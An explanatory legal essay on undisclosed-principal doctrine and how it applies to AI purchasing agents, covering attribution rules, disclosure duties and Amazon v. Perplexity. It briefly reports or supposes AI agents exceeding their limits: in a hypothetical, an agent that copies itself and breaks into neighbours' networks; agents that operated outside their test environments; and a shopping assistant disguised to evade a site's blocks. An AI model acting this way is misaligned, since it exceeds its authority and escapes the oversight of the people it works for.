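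An agent that withholds its principal's name during negotiations may still have to reveal it in a lawsuit. In *Hersom v Bernett* (1954), a man sold stolen goods while saying that he was only an agent for someone he did not name. The buyer had to return the goods to their true owner and sued the seller. The judge rejected the seller's account of who his principal was and held him personally liable on the contract, even though he had said he was acting for someone else.

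In Singapore, Seah signed a three-year licence to run a duck rice stall in a food court. The operators cut off the electricity about sixteen months before the licence was due to end, and he sued them for $204,914.98 for the remaining period, along with other sums. Under cross-examination, he admitted that he did not own the stall's business. His wife, Wee, then joined the case as his undisclosed principal, but the evidence suggested that she did not own it either. Her tax returns left out the stall's sales, and a company, rather than Wee, had written to ask for lower rent during a bird flu outbreak.

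In *Seah Boon Lock and Another v Family Food Court*, Ang (2007) let Seah sue on behalf of a principal whom nobody had identified. The couple ran their stalls through a complicated mix of companies and sole proprietorships, and Ang thought that trying to establish the legal owner would be a distraction. The food court knew it was dealing with a family business and could foresee that the family would bear the losses. Ang also relied on a leading textbook's view that an agent who sues on its own contract need not reveal that it has a principal, and reasoned that it therefore need not reveal who the principal is.

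The food court objected that it could not know what defences it had against an unknown person. For instance, the principal might have owed it money that it could set off against the claim. Ang replied that the food court had not suggested any such defence and that none seemed likely on the facts. The second point is stronger, because it is hard to suggest defences against someone you cannot identify.

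The Court of Appeal upheld the result but rejected this reasoning. Phang (2008), in *Family Food Court (a firm) v Seah Boon Lock and Another*, wrote that the trial judge should have found that Seah was acting for himself. A court should not accept a party's claim that somebody else is the principal if that party cannot say who. A plaintiff who claims damages on behalf of an undisclosed principal must also identify that principal.

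Under Phang's approach, if nobody can prove who the principal was, the court treats the person who signed as the principal, which requires that a person signed. This fallback let Seah sue in his own right, and a similar one worked against the seller in *Hersom*.

### Rules that require a name

Some contract rules let the counterparty demand the principal's name without waiting for a trial. The *Principles of European Contract Law* (Trans-Lex, 2025) are model rules, drafted by a commission of scholars under Ole Lando, that parties can choose to apply to their contract. They treat an agent who acts in a principal's name differently from an intermediary who contracts in its own name.

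Article 3:203 covers an agent who says "I am buying for a client and will tell you later who it is". If the counterparty asks for the name and the agent does not give it within a reasonable time, the contract binds the agent. An agent who had authority and answers in time is not bound. The American rule for unidentified principals is stricter and generally makes the agent a party from the start. The European rule gives the agent a strong reason to answer, but a counterparty that never asks may have no claim against the agent.

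If the broker orders in its own name, article 3:301 initially binds only the broker and the supplier. If the broker becomes insolvent, commits a fundamental breach, or is clearly going to commit one, article 3:303 lets the supplier demand the principal's name and address and claim against the principal directly. Article 3:302 likewise lets the principal learn the supplier's name and enforce the contract if the broker fails the principal.

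The supplier may still not recover the full price, because the pump maker can raise any defences that the broker had against the supplier and any that it has itself against the broker. If the pump maker has already paid the broker $30,000 of the $40,000 when the broker collapses, the supplier can claim only the remaining $10,000. Article 3:304 requires the supplier to give notice before claiming, and from then on the pump maker may no longer pay the broker. A supplier that gets the pump maker's name quickly may therefore recover more, but the name has to come from the broker, which has just failed and may be slow to provide it.

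The European Principles also make silence somewhat riskier. Under article 4:107, fraud includes deliberately withholding information that good faith requires a party to disclose. A court would consider how important the information appeared and whether the other side could reasonably have discovered it. Someone in Randall's position could argue that the buyer's identity obviously mattered to him, but would have to explain why he did not ask.

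Article 926 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020) requires an agent to name its principal if it contracted in its own name, the counterparty did not know about the agency, and the agent fails to perform because of the principal. The counterparty can then claim against either the agent or the principal, but cannot change its choice afterwards. If the pump maker never gave the broker the money for the motor controllers, the supplier would be entitled to know who the pump maker is.

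The article also lets the principal claim against a counterparty that is at fault, unless the counterparty would not have made the contract if it had known about the principal. This exception applies even if nobody lied. It would have given Randall a much better defence, because he would never have knowingly sold to Dyster.

UNIDROIT (2004), an intergovernmental organisation in Rome, takes a simpler approach in its Principles of International Commercial Contracts. Under article 2.2.4, if the counterparty neither knew nor should have known that it was dealing with an agent, the contract generally affects only the agent and the counterparty. But if the agent contracts for a business and claims to own it, the counterparty can also claim against the real owner once it discovers who that is. In *Watteau v. Fenwick*, the brewers allowed their beerhouse manager to buy mineral waters. If he had passed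 himself off as the owner and left a bill for mineral waters unpaid, the supplier could have pursued the brewers under this exception.

Under the UNIDROIT rule, a hidden principal usually has neither the right to enforce the contract nor any liability under it. The rule therefore discourages secrecy by a pump maker that intends to pay its bills, but a pump maker that plans to leave an underfunded broker with the debt may benefit from hiding.

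Under the English and American cases, a supplier that cares who is buying should ask before it accepts the order. If the broker declines to answer, as it usually can, the supplier can refuse to sell. If the broker falsely says it has no client, knowing that the supplier would have refused to sell to the pump maker, the supplier has good grounds to cancel. If the supplier never asks, it will usually have to accept the pump maker as its customer, because the law usually allows an agent to stay silent about its principal.

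## Who answers when the agent is software

In each of these cases a person made the deal, and the seller could sue that person even if it never found the hidden client. That is why Cardozo thought Barber had lost nothing by dealing with Booth. When software places the $40,000 order, the seller has no one in Booth's position to sue. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the New York law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. American law has not settled which human or company should answer for them.

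Responsibility is least certain when an agent injures someone or makes an expensive mistake. An unpaid bill is simpler because whoever used the software to place the order usually has to pay, but the supplier may not know who that is.

### A tool or a legal agent

Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who was the sole Reporter (chief drafter) of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, does not think AI agents are agents in the Restatement's sense. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews DeMott's forthcoming article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. It describes an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not as the legal agent of either.

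A legal agent must be a person who agreed to the role. The agent owes the principal loyalty and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets. Software cannot agree to anything and owns nothing, so it cannot be a legal agent. Its ability to work without supervision does not change this because, as Mik adds, legal personality comes from a legislature's decision, not from technical complexity.

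If this is right, a pump maker that orders motor controllers through software is buying them itself, much as if it had sent a fax, and is a party to the contract from the start. Because there is no legal agent, the pump maker is not, strictly speaking, an undisclosed principal, and the supplier can make it pay without relying on the undisclosed principal doctrine.

The tool view also avoids the question of whether software had actual authority, which depends on what an agent reasonably believed, because a tool has no beliefs to assess. If the pump maker set a $25,000 limit and the software exceeded it, the pump maker's own equipment malfunctioned. To escape the contract, the pump maker would need a ground other than lack of authority, such as mistake.

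Other writers find agency law more useful. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses it to analyse the problems AI agents create, and Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes applying it to them and updating it over time. But an unpaid supplier would gain little if a court called the software a legal agent. The supplier could in theory sue the software as well, but the software would have no money.

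DeMott would still borrow the rules on apparent authority. Courts could use them to hold a firm liable if it presents a tool to outsiders as able to deal on its behalf. The supplier cannot see what instructions the pump maker gave its software, so it seems unfair to let the pump maker rely on them later.

Mik doubts this is necessary, since the user of a tool is liable anyway. It may not work either, because the supplier has to believe it is dealing with somebody's agent. Mik points out that someone using a shopping bot on Amazon's website would probably not distinguish between Amazon and the bot. That belief is even harder to establish if the software runs unseen in the background, or if the supplier has an AI agent too.

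Mik seems right about an order from the pump maker's own email address, because the supplier would think it was hearing from the pump maker itself. DeMott's suggestion has more force if the pump maker has told suppliers to deal with "our purchasing agent" and the suppliers think of the agent as something separate. But the suggestion can't help a supplier that has never heard of the pump maker.

Treating software as a legal agent would also affect what a company is taken to know, because the law generally treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its agent knows. DeMott thinks applying this rule to AI agents could simplify litigation, since outsiders find it hard to prove what a company knew. Mik is more cautious, because a company might then count as knowing everything its software had processed, and "knowledge" stored in a neural network is difficult to extract.

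If the supplier emails the software that the motor controllers are an older version, the pump maker should not be able to complain later that nobody told it. Under the electronic commerce statute in force in most American states, a message counts as received once it reaches a system that the recipient uses for such messages, even if no individual is aware of it. Receipt does not settle what the pump maker knew, but a court can start from it without having to decide what, if anything, the software knew.

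### Whose order was it?

That statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows "electronic agents" to form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. They can also form one with a human. Massachusetts law still contained this wording in March 2026, as the Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* shows. The pump maker therefore cannot avoid the bill just because none of its staff read the emails.

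Section 14 allows for a contract to exist, and section 9 determines whose it is. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner. According to the drafters' comments, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which is described there as a tool.

In one of the drafters' examples, which is very close to the $40,000 order, a company programs its computer to issue a purchase order for goods when it receives certain inventory information. That purchase order, though, includes the company's name or other identifying information. The drafters warn that "issues of proof will be paramount" when people click "I agree" on a website anonymously. The Act makes the pump maker responsible for its software's order, but the supplier still has to show that the software was the pump maker's.

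The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed text in July 2024, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected result alone does not change this.

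To identify that person, the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law recommends looking for whoever has the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. These factors can point to different parties. The procurement service deployed and configured the purchasing software, but the pump maker got the motor controllers.

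If a court decides that the procurement service was the user, the old doctrine applies again, because Article 7 does not displace agency law and, as the guide notes, the user may well be acting for someone else. The service would then be in Booth's position, with the pump maker as its hidden principal.

Attribution in this sense only connects an order to a person instead of to the machine. UNCITRAL distinguishes it from authentication, which verifies that a particular person sent the order, and from liability, which depends on other law. Attribution is usually a step towards liability, but a supplier can know that the "user" owes it money without knowing who the user is.

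Countries can also adopt an optional article on unexpected actions. Under this article, a supplier cannot rely on an order that the buyer could not reasonably have expected its software to place, if the supplier knew or should have known that the buyer did not expect it. Suppose the software orders 40,000 motor controllers for a factory that uses 400 a year. A supplier that knows the factory should probably call before shipping. If the supplier does not know who is buying, it has much less reason to be suspicious, so a buyer that hides its identity weakens its own defence.

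The drafters considered requiring parties to disclose information, including the identity of whoever deployed the system, but decided against it. Article 9 only preserves disclosure duties that exist under other laws.

The Model Law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to governments in December 2024, and the Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt it along with other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Businesses could also use contract terms to similar effect. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) builds on the Model Law, but the May draft did not yet have the European Law Institute's approval.

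A Canadian tribunal held a company responsible for its software without needing a special statute. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to compensate him. As Mik notes, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, not as a separate entity.

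*Moffatt* was about misleading information, not an unpaid bill, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The customer was also using Air Canada's own website, so unlike a supplier with an anonymous order, he knew whom to sue.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also regards AI agents as tools. At a conference in Austin in September 2026, he rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own, and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

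Ferguson was giving his opinion, not announcing a rule. Earlier in the year, Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer protection director, said the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in rulemaking (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC is instead relying on its existing powers. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments.

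None of this lets the supplier collect its money, because only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" is more relevant. Zweifel-Keegan takes it to mean that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits they set. The supplier could use such logs to prove that the pump maker was behind the order, but the pump maker or the procurement service would hold them.

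### Three versions of the unpaid order

Suppose the supplier ships the motor controllers and still hasn't been paid thirty days later. Assume that the pump maker really was the buyer and, in the versions with software, ran the software itself.

| Who placed the order | Whom the supplier can sue | What the supplier must first find out |
|---|---|---|
| A human broker with a hidden client | The broker, or the pump maker | For the broker, nothing new. For the pump maker, its name and proof that it authorised the broker |
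| Software with a named user | The pump maker | Proof that the order really was the pump maker's |
| Software with an unnamed user | The pump maker | The pump maker's name, and the same proof |

The supplier can sue the human broker without having heard of the pump maker. The broker then has a good reason to name the pump maker, because it will want the pump maker to cover the bill. The broker may have no money, but the supplier could have checked its credit before shipping.

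If software names the pump maker as its user, the supplier has one party to sue, as it would if a human broker had disclosed the client. The supplier could also have checked the pump maker's credit. However, a swindler can easily tell software to sign its emails with the pump maker's name. If the pump maker denies placing the order, the supplier might point out that the emails came from the pump maker's system and carried its digital signature, or that its factory accepted the goods. A human broker who falsely claimed to represent the pump maker would be liable to the supplier for that claim, but with software the supplier would have to find the swindler.

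If the user is unnamed, the pump maker still owes the $40,000, but the supplier could not check its credit before shipping and now cannot send it a demand or name it in a lawsuit. For a pallet of motor controllers, the delivery address may be enough to identify the buyer. But the address may belong to a warehouse that receives goods for hundreds of firms, and a seller of data or software would not have one. Without a useful address, the supplier would have to trace the buyer through an email account or a payment record, which could cost a good part of $40,000 and would hardly be worthwhile for a $400 order.

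The unnamed user also has an unfair choice. If the price of motor controllers rises before delivery, the pump maker can come forward, prove the software was its own and demand the goods at the agreed price. If the price falls, it can stay hidden and buy elsewhere. English judges prevented something similar in *Keighley* when they refused to let a hidden principal later adopt an unauthorised bargain. The problem is much smaller with a human broker, because the broker is bound whichever way the price moves.

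A careful supplier would refuse to ship on credit to a buyer it could not identify. But suppliers are automating their sales too, and their software may accept an order that a credit manager would question.

### Connecting an action to a human

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the supplier's problem one of "thin identity", which means connecting each AI action to a human principal. In their example, set in 2030, an AI app offers to speed up your slow home internet, and you tap "Yes". The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends small open-source agents to survey nearby access points.

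Three months later, two FBI agents come to your door. Your network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, by entering default passwords. According to the logs, something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the arrangement, but nobody admits to running it. The open-source agents no longer exist, and a network-mapping service they consulted claims it only passed on data from its users.

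The label in the log identifies a software product, not the person using it. Arbel and colleagues think it would be naive to assume that the model's maker ordered the intrusion. The agent might have been working for you or for the mapping service. It might also have fallen into a trap set by a stranger's agents.

Better records would solve only part of this problem, because people have reasons to avoid being found. Even a user who means no harm risks liability by running an agent, so would rather its actions were hard to trace. People already hide behind subsidiaries and stolen credit cards, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than setting up a company or stealing an identity.

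Finding the human does not guarantee that anyone is liable. You only tapped "Yes", and according to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that American hacking laws extend poorly to autonomous agents because they require a person to access a computer intentionally. Contract law favours the supplier more, since the pump maker need not have known about the particular order to be liable for it. Even so, a supplier can win and collect nothing. Arbel and colleagues warn that a principal may be abroad, dead, hard to locate or unable to pay.

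Their remedy is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other AIs. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate, and anyone could then trace it to the owners.

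Suppose the pump maker's owners set up an A-corp to do the company's purchasing. A supplier that checked the certificate would know which A-corp it was dealing with and could sue it for the $40,000. This would put a party back in Booth's position.

The A-corp's owners could still leave it with only $1,000 in the bank, much as the group behind TPT Shipping kept the risks of chartering in a separate company. Arbel and colleagues say that owners could face responsibility where they could reasonably have prevented harm, but it is not clear that this would cover an ordinary debt. The supplier also has to check for the certificate, because without it the A-corp has legally done nothing. People who want to stay hidden will not volunteer for such a system, so Arbel and colleagues think the law would have to require it.

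Arbel and colleagues also want a separate company because they think that AI agents will increasingly pursue their own goals, and that the law should therefore be able to penalise an AI directly by taking resources from it. For that, courts would need to tell one AI agent from another, which they call "thick identity". The supplier only needs to know who owes the money, not which copy of the purchasing software wrote to it.

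Shruti Rajagopalan is more sceptical of legal personhood. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient and that the real issue is enforcement. The law has recognised nonhuman persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers for two thousand years, but they have acted through human officeholders who could be located, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An A-corp would have human owners to locate, but perhaps no human officer who could explain why it ordered the motor controllers.

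### Suing the operator or the model vendor

If the user is hard to find, the supplier may prefer to sue a company that is easier to trace, and sometimes it already can. For example, if the pump maker's order goes out in the procurement service's own name, the service is liable as a human broker would be. Liability is harder to establish when the order names nobody and comes from software that the service runs for hundreds of customers.

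There are good reasons to make the service pay. It signed up the pump maker, receives its subscription fees and can limit how much the software spends. It could also check each customer once, which would save every supplier from having to check every buyer. Rasmusen's argument about who can avoid a loss most cheaply might then favour holding the service liable, at least when the loss comes from a customer whose identity the service never verified.

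But Booth chose to buy the asphalt blocks and knew what they cost, while the service may not know that the order exists. It would be answering for all its customers' debts, and would have to charge reliable customers more to cover the others. (A firm that agrees to cover unpaid bills for a fee is different, because it has chosen the risk.) An underfunded service could collect fees until the first large claim and then close. And if the pump maker runs its own software, the operator is the same company that the supplier cannot find.

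The model vendor probably has more money, but the case against it is weaker. Its customer is often the procurement service, so the vendor may never have heard of the pump maker. UNCITRAL's Model Law attributes the system's actions to the person using it and leaves the conduct of outside service providers to other law.

Ferguson raised a related objection in 2024, when he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that penalising the developer of a general-purpose tool because other people might misuse it would discourage innovation. The FTC has since withdrawn the order. Rytr's tool could produce the deceptive reviews itself, whereas the model may have worked correctly even when the pump maker fails to pay.

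A vendor could still be liable for a defective product. *Acting with AI* (2026), which deals with harm caused by AI agents, would apply the ordinary rules on product defects and warnings where someone uses an agent purely as a tool. If a defect made the software order ten times too many motor controllers, the pump maker might have a claim against the company that supplied it, but that company would not become the buyer in its place. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, without a vendor hosting them. If vendors had to pay their users' debts, they would charge more, and users who wanted to avoid the cost and the scrutiny would have another reason to switch to downloaded models.

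A narrower rule for operators could follow article 3:203 of the European Principles, which binds an agent to the contract if it will not name the principal within a reasonable time. If the $40,000 went unpaid, the procurement service would have to give the supplier the pump maker's verified name or pay the bill itself. The service would have a reason to check who its customers were, but would not have to pay the debts of an insolvent customer it had properly identified. The supplier would still need to know which service to ask, and the rule would not apply to a pump maker that ran its own software under an invented name.

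## The case for naming the principal to every counterparty

A supplier that sold to an AI agent with an unnamed user has no broker to hold responsible. The simplest remedy would be to require every AI agent to name its principal to whoever it deals with. The pump maker can give its name for almost nothing, while the supplier might spend thousands of dollars finding it out later. Someone who thinks Cardozo was right about Booth could therefore still want a different rule for software.

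### What a supplier does with a name

A supplier that knows the pump maker's name can check the firm's credit and reputation, and see whether it still owes the supplier money for the last delivery. The name may belong to a shell company with $1,000 in the bank, but the supplier is much better off learning this before it ships the goods.

Some sellers also have a legal duty not to deal with certain buyers. American sanctions forbid sales to listed people and companies, and the Treasury can fine a seller that did not know its customer was on the list. Export controls can apply even to motor controllers, because certain high-frequency models can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. An exporter of these models may need a licence, and the authorities will want to know who is going to use them. A certificate without a name might be enough where a buyer only needs a qualification, but somebody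 has to check the buyer's name against a sanctions list.

A name can also show a supplier that several agents work for the same buyer. Suppose the supplier gives each new customer up to $50,000 of credit, and ten agents each order $40,000 of motor controllers on credit in the same week. If all ten work for the pump maker, the supplier has unknowingly lent $400,000 to one company. A permanent customer number would work equally well if the pump maker could not obtain more than one, so this argument supports consistent identification, which need not include a name.

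Finally, the supplier may need to reach the principal after the sale. If it discovers that the motor controllers can catch fire, it has to warn whoever installed them. If an agent asks for a new quote every ten minutes, the supplier needs to reach someone who can switch it off. A procurement service could handle both problems if the supplier knew which service to contact, but a pump maker that runs its own software doesn't use one.

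### Riedl and Desai's disclosure problem

Riedl and Desai call what a counterparty does not know about an agent's principal the "disclosure problem." They argue that computer scientists have neglected it because work in the field usually considers only two parties, the agent and the person who gives it a goal. Agency law also covers the counterparty. Riedl and Desai interpret an agent's liability for a hidden principal's contract as an incentive to share information, since a broker can avoid this liability by naming the client.

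Software has no money to lose, so this incentive does not work on it. Even for human agents, the incentive was never very strong. Booth accepted liability for the asphalt blocks and still did not name Kelly, as the common law allowed. A duty to name every principal would therefore do much more than replace the incentive lost when software takes the broker's place.

Riedl and Desai's best example is a bot that books restaurant tables and resells the reservations. The restaurant's customers have to pay more to eat there, and the restaurant loses business if nobody turns up. Without a financial guarantor, the restaurant can seek compensation only from the bot's developer, if it can identify them. But it may not want to refuse every AI agent, because the next one could be booking for a couple who come every month. If agents named their principals, the restaurant could accept the couple and turn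 away the reseller.

Restaurants already take a name with each booking, but a reseller can supply as many names as it needs, so the restaurant would need some way to verify them.

Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI models to tell counterparties that they are AIs and whom they represent. Developers already train models to be honest, but this mostly means giving the user accurate information. Riedl and Desai would extend that honesty to counterparties. They also suggest that future courts might hold developers who leave out this training liable for harm.

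However, a model can disclose only information it has. The procurement service may have the pump maker's name in its account records but not pass it to the model. And if a swindler tells the model that it works for the pump maker, even an honest model will repeat the lie.

The proposal also conflicts with another of Riedl and Desai's recommendations, that developers should train agents to be loyal, which they define as putting the principal's benefit above everything except obeying the law. Suppose Harvard had used an AI agent to buy land in Boston. The law did not require Harvard to identify itself to the sellers, so a loyal agent would have kept Harvard's name secret, while an agent that was honest in Riedl and Desai's sense would have revealed it.

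Developers could avoid this conflict by teaching agents that they may decline to name a principal but must never deny having one or invent one. The courts made a similar distinction between Booth's silence and the lie in *Archer v Stone*. The rule would be sensible, but it would not tell every counterparty who the principal is.

Riedl and Desai expect online shops' existing payment checks to handle much of the disclosure that sellers want, so they do not think every purchase needs a new system. Their case is therefore strongest where an agent can make commitments before anyone checks its identity or ability to pay. A principal could then have its agent negotiate several risky deals and back out of the ones that go badly.

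### Checks that a service could run

A supplier cannot easily tell how a developer trained the agent emailing it, so it may prefer to run its own checks. In *Know Your Agent* (2026), Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, describes some that it could use. He wrote the briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses. It deals mainly with agents acting for individuals, though he thinks much of it also applies between businesses.

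Whenever an agent asks for something consequential, the service would check the operator's digital signature and refuse a request without one. It would then check that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force. The service would also apply its own limits, such as a spending cap, and ask the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. If it went ahead, it would send the person a receipt so they could see what the agent had done and challenge it.

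If the supplier had run these checks on the $40,000 order, it would have verified the procurement service's signature and then looked for the pump maker's permission. If that permission only covered orders up to $25,000, the supplier would have rejected the order, and nobody would have had to argue later about whether the software had authority.

The briefing also lists what a service should want to know about each request: who runs the agent, which agent it is, who asked it to act, what they allowed, whether the request stays within those limits, and how to stop the agent and put things right. But Loosemore wants a service to check permissions "without demanding to know more about the person than it needs to". A housing office arranging a repair needs to know which tenant is asking, while a shop that has already received payment may only need to know that the buyer authorised the purchase.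 Know Your Agent therefore supports naming the operator more consistently than naming the principal.

The rule against unsigned requests also works only for agents that identify themselves as software. Others use the customer's own browser or phone, and their activity may look identical to the customer's. Loosemore says that a valid login shows control of the account but does not prove that a human performed the action. Bot-detection software can sometimes flag a likely agent, but it cannot reliably establish whether the customer sent it. Spending caps and fresh confirmations are more useful because they apply to everyone.

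Naming the principal would not solve every problem that AI causes for these services either. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400 percent after a company launched an AI platform to file them. The difficulty there was the number of objections. People were using AI to help them object, and a tax office normally knows whose house it is valuing.

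### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

European law already requires some disclosure, but less than Riedl and Desai want. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A provider is broadly a company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

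Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. This duty began the same day for new systems, while providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists AI agents, alongside chatbots and avatars, among the systems covered by the duty to inform people. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, an agent must identify itself as AI to third parties as well as to its own user. The provider must build this in unless it can reliably rule out contact with people. The final guidelines, completed on 20 July 2026, still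 give AI agents as an example, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*.

If the supplier were in the EU, the software emailing its sales clerk would therefore have to say that it was software, unless this was already obvious, but not that it was buying for the pump maker. The notice might still turn the pump maker from an undisclosed principal into an unidentified one. The clerk would then have a good reason to ask whose software it was, but Article 50 gives no right to an answer.

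If the supplier used its own AI agent to sell, it would not even have to be told that the buyer's agent was an AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami* that the duty applies only when an AI system interacts directly with a natural person. Two agents could therefore agree on the price and delivery date without either having to identify itself to the other. Article 50 of the EU AI Act protects people from mistaking software for a human, so a supplier that wants to know who will pay needs some other rule.

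### Naming the business behind a phone call

Under US Federal Communications Commission rules, a call that uses an artificial or prerecorded voice must begin by identifying the business or person responsible for it. A business must give the name under which it is registered with the state authorities, along with a telephone number.

The Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule imposes a similar duty on telemarketers. They must promptly identify the seller, so a call centre has to name its client and does not have the choice that the common law gave Booth.

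In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. An AI agent that calls homes to sell solar panels must therefore name the responsible solar company, even if it generates its speech during the call instead of playing a recording. The caller generally needs the recipient's consent too. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that district courts need not follow the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but a court would struggle to justify finding that a synthetic voice is not artificial.

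The rules apply less clearly when the agent is the buyer. The Telemarketing Sales Rule is about selling, and its identification duty does not apply to most calls to businesses. The rule on artificial voices covers more than sales calls, so, read literally, it applies to an AI agent that phones a restaurant to book a table. The agent would have to say who was responsible for initiating the call, but that could be either the diner or the company that runs the agent.

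Strict naming duties on sales calls make sense because people who answer the phone have not chosen to deal with the caller, and they cannot tell a company to stop calling if they don't know which company it is. By contrast, a supplier that advertises motor controllers has invited contact and can refuse to sell to anyone who will not give a name. The telephone rules therefore support naming the principal when an agent approaches people uninvited, but they are a weaker precedent for ordinary purchases.

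### When the seller already knows the customer

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's own account. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objects that the assistant does not identify itself as software, even though Amazon can see whose account it is using.

An earlier Perplexity service had also hidden its customers from Amazon. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts it managed itself. That put Perplexity in much the same position as Booth. Amazon objected, among other things, that the customers might have trouble returning their goods. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop.

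Comet used the customers' own accounts, but presented itself to Amazon as Google's Chrome browser. Browsers normally identify themselves to a website with a short piece of text called the user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet. Amazon found another way to restrict Comet in August 2025, but Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the restriction. Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

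Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, and its Californian equivalent. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction later in March and overturned it on 4 August.

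The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the appeals judges held that this means a person. They called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon. Perplexity's servers analysed screenshots and sent instructions back to the customer's browser, but only the browser communicated with Amazon. If Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly, the result might have been different.

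The court avoided making a general rule for AI agents. It said it was not addressing whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, it also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might be able to sue them for using an agent that its terms forbid.

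Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then continued in the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

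Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before, complaining that it did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see people's passwords or payment methods.

A seller may want more than the customer's name. Amazon has a reasonable security concern, since an attacker who tricks a shopping assistant might gain control of a customer's account. But Kaba also complains that Comet may not choose Amazon's best price or recommendations, and does not offer to add products to an existing delivery. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and critics suspect that Amazon's disclosure rules are partly meant to keep out competitors.

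Mandatory disclosure would therefore help sellers exclude agents for bad reasons as well as good ones. A shop could turn away any software that compares its prices with a competitor's. Barber wanted a similar power to exclude Kelly, but Cardozo refused to grant it after the sale.

The dispute also suggests that large sellers may not need a new law. Amazon can write a disclosure rule into its terms, then detect and block agents that break it. A small supplier has fewer engineers and lawyers, so it might benefit more from such a law, although it can always ask for a name before shipping.

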